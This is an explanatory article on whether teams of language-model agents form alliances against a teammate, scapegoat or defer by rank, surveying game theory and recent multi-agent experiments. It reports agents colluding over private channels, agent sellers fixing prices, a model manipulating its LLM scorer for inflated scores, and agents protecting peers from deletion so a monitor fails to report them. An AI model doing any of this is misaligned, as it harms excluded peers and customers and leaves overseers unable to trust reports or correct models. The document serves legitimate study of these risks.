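# How Teams of AI Agents Can Form Alliances Against a Peer

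## Teams of AI agents and what an alliance against a peer is

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works in repeated steps towards a goal someone gave it. At each step, it reads its situation, takes an action such as running a program or sending a message, and reads the result. Companies and researchers now assign several agents to one task. The agents split the job, write to each other, share files and money, and in some teams can accept or reject each other's work. Agents with that power could use it together against a teammate. Researchers disagree about whether agents do this without being told to, and about whether they put the blame on one member or compete for rank.

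### How a team is built

Each agent starts from a model and a prompt, the text that sets out its role and goal. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory, and a team as several agents that can also send each other messages. The tools are functions the agent can call, for example to search the web, edit a file or pay a bill. The memory may hold more than the agent's own past. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists earlier messages, tool results, the state of a shared workspace and other agents' contributions. Memory matters for alliances because an agent with no record of the last vote cannot return a favour in the next one. Message channels matter too, because direct messages let two agents make an arrangement the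 others never read, which is hard to do if every message goes to everyone.

Many teams have a manager. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the orchestrator-worker design, in which a manager agent divides the task among workers, and there may also be agents that only supervise. OpenAI offers developers a similar design, in which a root agent can start a tree of subagents. Workers in such a team need not have any authority over one another.

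In other teams, the members interact more. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built two such teams for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). One was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed the agents on their contact lists at every turn. The other was a software team in which a project manager assigned tickets and programmers wrote in a shared codebase, each asking a fellow programmer to approve the result or reject it with comments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents run a simulated fishery with a common treasury. They wrote laws as short computer programs and passed them by majority vote, and a law could move money between members or exile one of them. The software team and the fishery both give agents approval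 authority, the power to accept, reject or block a peer's work, spending or continued membership. An agent's peer is another agent on the same team with no fixed authority over it.

In an imaginary example, four agents (a researcher, a programmer, a tester and a writer) are building a website that compares train fares, with a shared budget of $1,000 for data and computing time. They communicate through a forum that all four can read and direct messages that only the recipient can read. Nobody is in charge. To spend money or hand in work, an agent files a request, and the other three vote on it. Two votes in favor approve the request, and two against reject it.

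Two members who always reject together can therefore block any request from the other two, but they need one more vote to get their own requests approved. Three who vote together can fund each other and leave the fourth with nothing. The prompts contain no instructions to do any of this.

### What an observer could see in the logs

The log of such a team records every message and its recipients, every request and every vote. It does not reliably record motives, so a useful definition is one that an observer can apply to behaviour. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in general, reasoning that an agent's behaviour comes from its model, memory, tools and interactions with others.

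A coalition against a peer is two or more agents that coordinate their votes, messages or actions to another agent's disadvantage. Suppose the tester privately messages the writer, proposing that they both reject whatever the programmer sends. Both then reject three of the programmer's requests in a row and approve similar ones from the researcher. The message is evidence of coordination, the votes are evidence that they carried out the plan, and the comparison with the researcher suggests that the programmer was disadvantaged. The case is much weaker if any of these is missing. In *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing agent teams, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found agents that planned together in their messages but then often chose harmless actions, which they call "collusion on paper".

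Nakamura and colleagues assess actions with a measure of regret. They subtract the team's score when the suspected coalition acts as it did from the team's score in normal operation, and call the coalition collusive if the difference reaches a chosen threshold. This measure detects damage to the common task but can miss a coalition that hurts one member while the team still builds the website. To detect that harm, an observer would need a separate measure, such as the share of each agent's requests that the others reject. In game theory, the word "coalition" does not itself imply wrongdoing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, use it for any group that agents form to cooperate.

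Factionalism is a looser pattern, in which a group splits into clusters along identity labels, such as the name of the company behind each model. These clusters need not oppose anyone. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, detect factionalism from votes and messages alone. Whenever one agent tells another how it is voting, they check whether the recipient votes the same way in the next round. They call a group factional only if agents vote with those who share their label more often than with those who don't, and the clusters of agreement line up with the labels.

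A group scapegoats a member when it blames that member more than the evidence supports. An observer has to know who was at fault to recognize this, so a good experiment plants the fault. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) ran a chain of six agents through a simulated supply process and put a defect at one of the first five steps, equally often at each, so always accusing the same one of those steps would be right 20% of the time. In the four-agent team, the website might show wrong fares because the researcher supplied bad data. If the other agents have all opened the data file and still report that the programmer's code failed, they may be scapegoating the programmer. Simple error can look much the same. The agents in Arslan's chain constantly named the first step as the source of the defect, a habit that would put the blame on whichever agent held that position.

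Status is a rank that others recognise by deferring, whether or not it reflects ability. To defer is to change one's answer or plan to match another agent's after a disagreement. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a Columbia University thesis, measured deference between pairs of agents. Two agents separately rated the sentiment of the same film review. Each then learned the other's credentials and rating, and could revise its own. The thesis measured deference as the share of trials in which an agent moved its rating towards its partner's. If the writer gives way to the researcher in six disagreements out of ten and the researcher gives way in only two, the researcher has status in that pair, even if the writer was right more often.

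Conformity is adopting a view because of how many agents hold it, whereas deference is adopting a view because a particular agent holds it. In the log, the tester might note that the code fails, see two approvals come in, and approve as well without running another test. One such case is weak evidence of conformity, since the tester may have taken the approvals as evidence that its own test was faulty. Rerunning the vote with the other votes hidden would help distinguish these explanations. Conformity also matters for coalitions, because three agents that each go along with the others can repeatedly vote three-to-nothing against the fourth without planning to.

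### Three things that resemble an alliance

Copies of one model that read the same material tend to make the same choices, even when they work independently. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". So two rejections of the programmer's work, seconds apart and in nearly the same words, are weak evidence of a pact. An observer would want to know whether the two voters had been in contact, and whether they also reject the same code when it is submitted under the researcher's name. If they reject it both times, the quality of the code is the likelier reason.

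Justified action against a rule-breaker is harder to tell from a coalition because it has the same outward signs. Say the programmer spends $400 without approval, and the tester and the writer agree in private to block its next requests. They have coordinated and voted to the programmer's disadvantage, but a rule and proof that the programmer broke it would distinguish this from an alliance. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for agent teams, distinguishes involvement in a bad outcome from culpability for it, and finds an agent culpable only if that agent's own certified conduct broke a duty on the register. Colluding agents can cause an innocent agent to be involved, but they cannot make it culpable on the paper's assumptions, one of which is that all influence passes through the recorded channel. For the team of four, this means asking whether a rule against unapproved spending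 existed, whether the log proves the breach, and whether the researcher would have been treated the same way.

Agents can also collude against an outsider. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers who all paid the same wholesale price, set their own selling prices and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Customers stood to lose from this, and no seller was the target. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a much larger case from METR, which evaluates AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. The target of that incident was an outside company, Hugging Face, rather than another agent.

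*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people do not want them to, for example in a market. An alliance against a peer has elements of both conflict and collusion, since some members work together at another member's expense.

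### Four grades of set-up

How much a coalition reveals about the agents depends on how far the set-up asked for it. There are four grades.

In an *instructed* set-up, someone tells the agents to ally against a peer, for example by ordering the tester and the writer in their prompts to keep money from the programmer. Nakamura and colleagues ran trials of this kind, using the prompt to give some agents an aim of their own. In a simulated classroom, one agent suggested to its partner that they nudge the others towards the heavy work on posters and keep the light jobs for themselves. Such trials are evidence of what agents are able and willing to do when asked.

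In a *rewarded* set-up, the agents gain from the behaviour, though nobody orders it. Each of the four might receive a personal score for the money it gets to spend, so the others gain when the programmer loses. Rehm's harshest fishery has this structure. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round, or 35 in all, but the lake can eventually supply only 28 without its stock shrinking, exactly enough for four. A group without savings can then meet its remaining members' needs without shrinking the stock by exiling one agent.

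In a *permitted* set-up, the agents have the means but no stated reason to use them. For example, the tester and the writer might have a private line that the other two agents lack. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a secret channel with no instruction to collude, and they call the result "unprompted collusion". "Permitted" is the fairer grade, because the experimenters built the channel as a probe and a line open to only two agents may itself work as a hint. One message they print from such a run is only a plan to divide up the chores so that none is done twice.

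In an *unprompted* set-up, the agents have no instruction, reward or dedicated mechanism for forming an alliance. The four would have only their ordinary job and messages, and the tester and the writer would begin to leave the programmer out. The consultancy in Shen and colleagues' study comes close to this. Some agents emailed ethical concerns about a proposal. Others, busy with their own parts of it, ignored those emails and then left the objectors off later ones. This observation comes from reading transcripts, and each agent may have dropped the objectors independently to get its work done, in which case they formed no coalition.

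A single experiment can have different grades for different behaviours. In Exclusion, a game designed by Del Giudice and colleagues, between 9 and 25 agents must each name a peer to remove in every round, and removal takes about two thirds of the votes. Voting a peer out is therefore instructed, so it is not evidence of the agents' inclinations. But the instructions do not tell agents to form groups, and the game does not reward them for siding with agents of the same label. If they split along the labels anyway, the split is unprompted, even though the experimenters made the labels visible. Similarly, the prompt in Barkett's thesis assigns the ranks of "senior expert and team leader" and "junior trainee", but leaves open how often the junior gives way. In Rehm's fishery, the grade changes with the supply of fish. Exile is merely permitted while the lake yields 50 units against a need of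 35, but becomes advantageous when the yield falls to 28.

### Three views

One view is that alliances and rivalries arise unprompted, because a majority that controls money and approvals can gain by using that control against the rest. Another is that the behaviour comes from the experiments, whose games, role names and prompts lead a model to act out a story it knows from human writing. A third is that agents conform rather than compete, so when a group turns on one member, most of the votes come from agents following the others.

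## The case that alliances and rivalries arise unprompted

There are three proposed reasons why alliances and rivalries might arise unprompted. First, a majority of agents can gain at the others' expense. Second, models may imitate group behaviour they learned from human writing. Third, an agent may mistake a peer's interference for hostility and tell other agents that the peer is hostile.

### Why a majority gains by leaving someone out

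Suppose the programmer, the tester and the writer have 100 units of computing time to divide, and any two of them can approve a split. Each needs as much as it can get for its own part of the job. A split is stable if no pair could approve a different one that gives both of its members more. A pair that holds less than 100 between them can always do this, by taking all 100 and sharing the extra. In a stable split, every pair must therefore hold at least 100 already:

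- programmer + tester ≥ 100
- programmer + writer ≥ 100
- tester + writer ≥ 100

Adding the three lines counts each agent's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 300, and the total at least 150. There are only 100 units, so no split is stable. Game theorists call the set of stable splits the core, which is empty in this game.

Say the programmer and the tester take 50 each. The writer, with nothing, can offer the tester 60 and keep 40. The programmer, now with nothing, can then offer the writer 50. Even an equal split is unstable, since any two agents could raise their shares from 33 to 50 by dropping the third. The team of four with its $1,000 budget has the same problem, except that it takes three agents to control the money. A split would be stable only if every trio held $1,000 between them, which would require a total of at least $1,333.

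Requiring all three agents to approve a new split removes the instability. One agent can gain only if another loses, and the agent that would lose can block the change, so any existing split of the 100 units is stable, however unequal.

A veto has a different effect. If the programmer can veto any split but needs one other vote to pass one, a split is stable only when the programmer and the tester hold all 100 units between them, and so do the programmer and the writer. This is possible only if the programmer has everything. If the tester had even 5 units, the programmer and the writer could approve a split that shared those 5 between them. The tester and the writer can still block any split by both voting against it, so a real veto holder might have to settle for less.

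The Shapley-Shubik power index takes account of that remaining power. Suppose the programmer has two votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three to pass. This is the veto rule again, because the tester and the writer have only two votes together. If the agents join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal agent is the one whose votes bring the total to at least three. The programmer is pivotal if it joins second or third. If it joins first, the second agent to join is pivotal. The programmer is therefore pivotal in four of the six possible orders, and the tester and the writer in one each. This gives the programmer an index of 4/6, although it has only half the votes, and the other two 1/6 each.

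The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that players who divide a fixed prize will form a minimal winning coalition, one just large enough to win. Any further member would take a share without helping the coalition win. In the team of four, each agent gets $333 if three split the budget and $250 if all four do.

People often behave this way in the laboratory. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, had groups of three divide a prize by majority vote. With one round of bargaining, 86% of the proposals at one university and 68% at another gave a meaningful share to just one of the other two players. At the first university, proposers who made such offers kept 77% of the prize on average. With three rounds, the game was much harder to analyse, and this complexity made the partners more equal by reducing the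 proposer's average share to just over half. But 77% of proposals there still left one player with less than a twentieth of the prize.

A player can be excluded without having done anything to deserve it. Agranov and colleagues analyse a three-round game in which each player makes one proposal, and each has a fallback payment if all three proposals fail. Suppose the prize is 100 and the fallbacks are 20 for the programmer, 30 for the tester and 40 for the writer, who propose in that order. In the last round, the writer would offer the programmer 20 for its vote and keep 80. Foreseeing this, the tester would make the programmer the same offer in the second round, because the writer's vote would cost 80. The writer would then get nothing, so it has no reason to refuse if the programmer claims all 100 in the first round. The writer has the best fallback but gets none of the prize, only because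 of the order of turns.

How far the payoff argument applies to a real team depends on whether its agents pursue the whole job or only their own parts. Agents on a team usually share a goal and have no use for money of their own. If the website suffers when the programmer has no budget, the other three have a reason to fund the programmer. But agents also usually get separate parts of a job. An agent whose prompt tells it to finish the tests needs computing time to do so, and the programmer's requests compete with its own.

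### When the group itself has a cost

Agents might also leave a peer out because working with many others is hard. Guo and colleagues model this as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or work alone, and core-stable if no set of agents would all gain by leaving to form a new group.

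In the model, a group's value is its members' best score in each skill, averaged across several skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. Members share this value equally. In the worked example, each agent in a pair gets about 0.10, but adding a third agent cuts each share to 0.02, even though the third has the best score in logic. By the same formula, each of the three would get about 0.3 by working alone, so the example doesn't prove that ganging up benefits the agents.

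Guo and colleagues also tested language models. Over 2,400 episodes, they asked GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 agents which groups they preferred. The resulting divisions were Nash-stable in 41.8% of cases with ordinary prompts, and in 73.2% with a prompt that took the agents through a comparison of coalitions step by step. The researchers argue that stability depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when asked again, even if the answer is a poor one. Because they asked the agents for coalition preferences, the experiment can't show that agents would seek coalitions unprompted. It does suggest that these models, from 2023 and 2024, were unreliable at working out which coalition served them best.

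### What agents learned from rewards alone

Before language models were available to test, researchers looked for alliances among agents trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The agents' training included no text about human groups, so they are a fairly clean test of the payoff mechanism.

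In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained three agents on a game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, it must give one of its chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share a reward of 1. If everyone discards everything, each player gets a third. If two players exchange chips, they get a half each and the third player gets nothing, but whoever gives first risks getting nothing back. The paper calls this an alliance dilemma, in which two players would both gain from trusting each other, but each is tempted to cheat or afraid of being cheated. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games of a simpler kind, 54% contained such a dilemma.

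The three agents quickly stopped giving chips away and formed no alliance, and their games ended in three-way draws. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied whatever a second agent did. The second agent learned to give chips, and the two of them shut out the third.

The researchers next added a contract channel. At every step, each agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it would take in return. If two agents made matching offers, the software forced both to carry them out. When only two of the three agents could use the channel, those two consistently shared the win. When all three could, their rewards fluctuated as they competed to be in the winning pair, much as one would expect from the majority game's empty core.

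This is mixed evidence that alliances arise unprompted. The set-up rewarded alliances throughout, yet the agents formed none until they had a partner they could rely on. In a less strict version, agents could break a contract and lose one point instead of being forced to comply. Alliances formed there too, but only because the training procedure pushed agents into offering contracts. Without that push, they would have learned early on to avoid the penalty by never signing.

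Language-model agents may need less help forming alliances, because they can make promises in messages, check the log to see whether a partner voted as agreed, and draw on many written examples of people trading favours. But a message doesn't bind anyone, so it is a much weaker guarantee than the contract channel.

Agents learned ranks more easily than alliances. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 separate populations of six agents each to play Chicken. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs, and each chose "hawk" or "dove" knowing only which agent it faced. A hawk that met a dove gained 5 points, while the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 points each. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if it played hawk much more often when the two met.

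The agents settled into pecking orders. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If a coin toss had decided each pair, about 98% of hierarchies would have contained one. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, and the top agent varied between populations, so a high rank did not indicate greater ability. The hierarchies also depended on agents recognizing their opponents, as dominance weakened the more often the researchers replaced the opponent's identity with a random number.

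A hierarchy could outlast most of its members. When the researchers put two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers' ranks relative to each other matched the old hierarchy in a median of 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Rachum and colleagues' explanation is that the experienced agents enforce the hierarchy. An experienced agent plays hawk against every agent it expects to yield, so a newcomer that resists loses 10 points and learns to yield.

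Nobody programmed these ranks, but the game always gave higher-ranked agents a larger reward, and the agents had no other work to do. The result is good evidence that a pecking order can arise when agents repeatedly contest something and remember whom they are facing. It is weaker evidence about a software team, where the agents have a shared product to finish and two that both insist on their own plan might lose an hour.

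### Imitating human groups

Much of the text that language models learn from is about people in groups, such as juries, offices, school classes and governments. An agent might read a log in which a colleague's work has failed twice and a vote is due. Human writing contains many ways to continue from there, including some in which the others privately agree to shut the colleague out. The agent could produce such a continuation without aiming to gain anything.

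Hammond and colleagues list human tendencies that models might pick up in this way and that would worsen conflict. People often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, judge fairness in their own favour, and take revenge. They add that training could strengthen such traits if developers select agents for beating other agents.

One of its own experiments shows that the documents a model is trained on can change how it behaves. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the scorer was presented as another language model, Llama tried to manipulate it in 4% of cases, and succeeded in getting scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When the scorer was presented as a human, it never tried.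 Nobody had told the model to manipulate the scorer. However, the task did reward a high score, and one model manipulating its scorer is quite different from a group of models turning against a peer.

Hammond and colleagues describe two other relevant experiments. Campedelli and colleagues (2024) found that assigning roles to agents, without telling them how to act, could lead to coercion and manipulation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a repeated game of cooperation over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups running on Claude cooperated 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. All the groups played the same game, so its payoffs can't explain the difference. Differences in the models' training must have contributed, though the experiment doesn't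 show whether these lay in the human writing they learned from or in the developers' later adjustments.

### Mistaking interference for hostility

Agents can get in each other's way by accident. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions, one to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass and the other to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Both drivers had the same aim, but to each of them the other car would have looked like an obstruction.

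In the team of four, the programmer might reorganise a folder while the tester is using it. The tester's run fails, and it writes in its memory that the programmer deleted its files. At the next vote, the tester reads this note, which doesn't mention that the deletion might have been an accident, and rejects the programmer's request. It also warns the writer, who rejects the request too. The programmer has lost two votes for no reason it can see, and has some grounds for thinking that the others are against it. The tester and the writer have formed a coalition based on a mistaken belief, and each further rejection makes that belief seem more accurate.

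There is evidence that errors grow as agents pass them on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite tested how many factual questions could still be answered from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also cite Ju and colleagues (2024), who planted false information in one agent and found that it spread through group chats and persisted in the stores of text that agents consult later. An accusation could presumably spread the same way.

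The middle step has less support. The driving experiment produced obstruction and the rewriting experiment produced distortion, but neither tested whether agents interpret obstruction as hostility. An obvious way to test this would be to study agents that share a codebase, where any of them can overwrite another's work.

### How sound agents can make a bad group

All three mechanisms can operate in a team whose members would each pass an individual safety test. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that agents can produce disastrous results together even when they are capable, have very similar objectives, and are aligned, meaning that each acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. The outcome also depends on how the agents affect each other, and testing one agent at a time can't measure that.

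The report goes further and suggests that a group may have goals that none of its members has. Its example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together they might shift users' political opinions in a consistent direction. In the same way, a team might steadily exclude the programmer although no agent in it has that aim. But in February 2025, the authors knew of no example of such collective agency among language-model agents.

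A test of the whole group can also miss exclusion. Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict only if some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. When the programmer and the tester take 50 units each and leave the writer with nothing, the writer could gain only at their expense, so the outcome doesn't count as conflict. All 100 units have been handed out, so a developer who looks only at the total would find nothing wrong.

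### What the view predicts

If agents form alliances for the payoff, alliances should be common where a majority can divide money or remove a member, and rarer where every agent must approve. They should be just large enough to win, and their membership should change as excluded agents make better offers. Private channels and enforceable promises should make alliances more frequent. Agents that are good at working out their own advantage should also join more of them.

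Imitation would produce a different pattern. Agents would sometimes split into camps even when they had nothing to gain, for instance according to the labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' Exclusion game. Models from different companies would behave differently under identical rules, and rewording a prompt to remove any hint of rivalry would reduce the effect.

If agents become hostile because they misread a peer's actions, hostility should follow accidents. It should increase when agents rely on short notes about past events, and decrease when they can look up what the peer did and why.

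This view requires alliances to appear in ordinary work, without a game, a secret channel or a prompt about rivals. It would be hard to defend if agents with real control over each other's budgets kept dividing those budgets fairly for long periods, even when two or three of the agents could have taken everything.

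## The case that experiments produce it, and the case that agents conform instead

Sceptics can accept that agents have ganged up on a peer in experiments and still doubt that they would do so in real work. Some think the experiments produce the behaviour. Others think agents are too agreeable and too similar to become rivals.

### How a set-up can produce its own result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the team of four would turn on the programmer. She gives each agent a personality, tells the team to vote one member out, and reads the logs. The other three vote against the programmer. The rules required a victim, so she learns little about what the agents would have done without that requirement, and the personalities may have made the programmer the obvious choice. The model may also have been following a familiar story from television or psychology textbooks. If she ran the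 game 50 times and published only the most dramatic exchange, readers couldn't tell how often such exchanges occur.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six conditions that a simulation should meet to count as evidence about human groups. The conditions' initials spell PIMMUR.

| Condition | What it requires | A way to fail it | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | Using identical copies of one model | 85.4% |
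| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | Writing "ten others chose A" into the prompt | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record between rounds | Having each agent act only once | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt contains only what the simulation needs to run | Telling agents to show the bias under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is testing | Using a famous game | 37.7% |
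| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people | Comparing results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

The researchers developed the conditions from a review of 39 papers, then searched four databases for simulations published between December 2022 and May 2026. They found 576 studies in 350 papers. Of these studies, 91.1% failed at least one condition, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The percentages in the table exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

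The researchers showed six recent models the instructions for each experiment and asked what it was testing. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Older models had been right in 50.8% of cases in the first review, though on a much smaller set of papers. Recognition was a particular problem in the experiments closest to alliance games. None of the studies in which agents bargained over how to divide something met the Unawareness condition, and neither did most hidden-role games, where agents typically try to work out which players are secretly working against them. Only 6.7% of those games met it. The condition was met in 61.1% of studies of collaboration and division of labour, so this objection is weaker against simulated workplaces.

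The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. This figure is less reliable, because one model flagged 72% of the prompts and another only 27%. The models also tended to count an assigned personality as steering, whereas human experts considered it a legitimate way to make agents differ.

The overall failure rate exaggerates the problem for research on alliances. The conditions are meant for studies that use agents to learn about people, and the researchers exempt studies of how groups of machines themselves behave. A team of identical copies fails the Profile condition, but a company might well deploy such a team. Realism also doesn't matter if nobody is making a claim about humans. Minimal-Control and Unawareness still matter because they help show whether the behaviour came from the agents or from the experimenter. More than half of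 the studies failed Minimal-Control, and more than half failed Unawareness.

### What happened when researchers removed the hints

The researchers also reran five published experiments under stricter conditions. One concerned the smallest possible alliance against a peer, two friends who share an enemy. In the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory, relations among three people are balanced if all three are friends, or if two are friends and both dislike the third. They are unbalanced if one person is friends with two people who are enemies. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

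In the original experiment, agents read a list of who liked whom and then said whether their own opinion of each of the others would be positive or negative. The rerun of this design produced balanced relations in 60.7% of cases. When the agents instead had to infer who liked whom from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Agents that saw the list often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Without the list, an agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

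The researchers also introduced the changes step by step. Letting the agents talk had a negligible effect by itself. Giving them varied profiles lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment brought the total reduction to 26 points. These results are the best evidence in the audit that a model's knowledge of a theory can make agents take sides.

Three other results changed. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster once the instruction to pass them on accurately was removed. In a test of herd behaviour, agents switched to the majority's answer less often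 when they had to learn their peers' opinions from a discussion instead of a count.

The fifth result, about how friendship networks grow, held up. In the original study, agents saw how many friends each candidate had, and a few agents ended up with a very large number of friends. The same pattern appeared when the researchers hid the numbers and let agents choose friends through conversation. The researchers had picked these five experiments partly because each failed Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the results don't show how many published findings would disappear. In the fake-news case, a third of the agents still believed the story, which suggests that the instruction strengthened the effect but wasn't its only cause.

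### Which transcripts people see

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out which activity came from agents acting on their own.

The method relies on the timing of posts. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site, and a person who tells an agent to post breaks that rhythm. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 suggested an agent running on its own schedule, and one above 1 suggested human involvement. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

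None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's own suggestions, and one was mixed. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement, because a technical fault can also cause it. But after a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents, the accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were actively operating them.

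Moltbook's most hostile posts therefore reveal a good deal about what its human users found entertaining, but they are a poor guide to how its agents usually behaved. Laboratory reports can be skewed in the same way, because a striking exchange is easier to publish than a hundred dull ones. Counting how many runs produced an alliance would be more informative.

### Mimicry, and what to call it

Critics have raised similar objections to a study in which agents protected other models from deletion without being told to. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that these models learned from human data and that people tend to protect each other, so what looks like loyalty may be imitation. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study anthropomorphises the models. In his view, the more robust interpretation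 is that they "are just doing weird things". Other critics suspect that the models recognised that they were in a simulation.

Dickerson's objection is about the cause of the behaviour, while Wallich's is about the language people use to describe it. Words such as "loyalty" and "grudge" imply a motive, so Wallich's objection doesn't apply to a definition of alliances based only on what agents do.

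Imitation can also do damage. Yujin Potter, one of the study's researchers, replied to the critics that its term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't claim a motive. Her colleague Dawn Song argued that if a model assigned to monitor another won't report its failures, oversight breaks down. Similarly, if the tester and the writer ally to block the programmer's budget, the programmer can't do its work, whether the two agents had something to gain or were imitating a familiar story about office politics.

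A company could also reproduce the experimenters' hints by accident, for example by calling one agent "senior", publishing a ranking of agents by output, or asking agents to rate each other. An effect that depends on such hints could then appear in ordinary work. But this reply doesn't apply to teams whose prompts contain no such hints.

If the experimental set-up causes the alliances, they should become rarer as researchers remove its hints one at a time. They should be most common in voting and elimination games, and rare among agents writing software together. Agents that form alliances should often mention the game, the theory or the expected result in their reasoning. Transcripts chosen at random should be much less dramatic than the published ones. Newer models might even behave more dramatically in famous experiments without becoming more hostile at work, because they recognise more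 of those experiments.

### Teams that split the difference

The other sceptical view starts from how agents handle disagreement. James Zou's group at Stanford University, with colleagues at Emory University and Apple, gave teams of four agents tasks in which one member knew far more than the rest (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*).

In one task, the agents imagine that they have crash-landed on the Moon and rank 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. NASA's ranking counts as the correct answer. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning, and in some runs told the team which agent was the expert. After four rounds of discussion, teams that knew who the expert was made errors 82% larger than the expert made alone, and teams that didn't know made errors 79% larger. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

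The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert explained that a heater was little use because the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and the spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent said both sides had valid points and proposed moving the heater up to about eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams did worse when their non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the team's shortfall) and better when their non-experts deferred more to the expert (−0.44). The shortfall also grew with team size, from two agents to four to eight.

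Those agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Teams that included stronger models made better use of expertise on question-and-answer tests. On the hardest test, a team without guidance scored 28%, but it would have scored 47.5% if it had followed a member with the right answer whenever there was one. Telling the team which agent had the most expertise on each question raised its score to 36%, above the 29% of its best single member. So the stronger agents used the information, though not fully.

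The habit of compromise also had a benefit. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was hardly worse. They suspect that both effects come partly from training that makes models agreeable, but they didn't compare these models with versions without that training.

This is evidence against the idea that agents easily become rivals. The agents didn't give the expert the status it deserved, and when one member held out in the published exchange, the others made it a new offer. But they shared a goal, had no money to divide and couldn't remove anyone. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would be as accommodating if a compromise cost them part of their own budget.

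### Agents that hardly affect each other

Moltbook provides evidence from a much larger group. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. They found that 91.4% of agents that posted never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. A program classified how comments related to posts and labelled 0.01% of the relations as conflict. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote.

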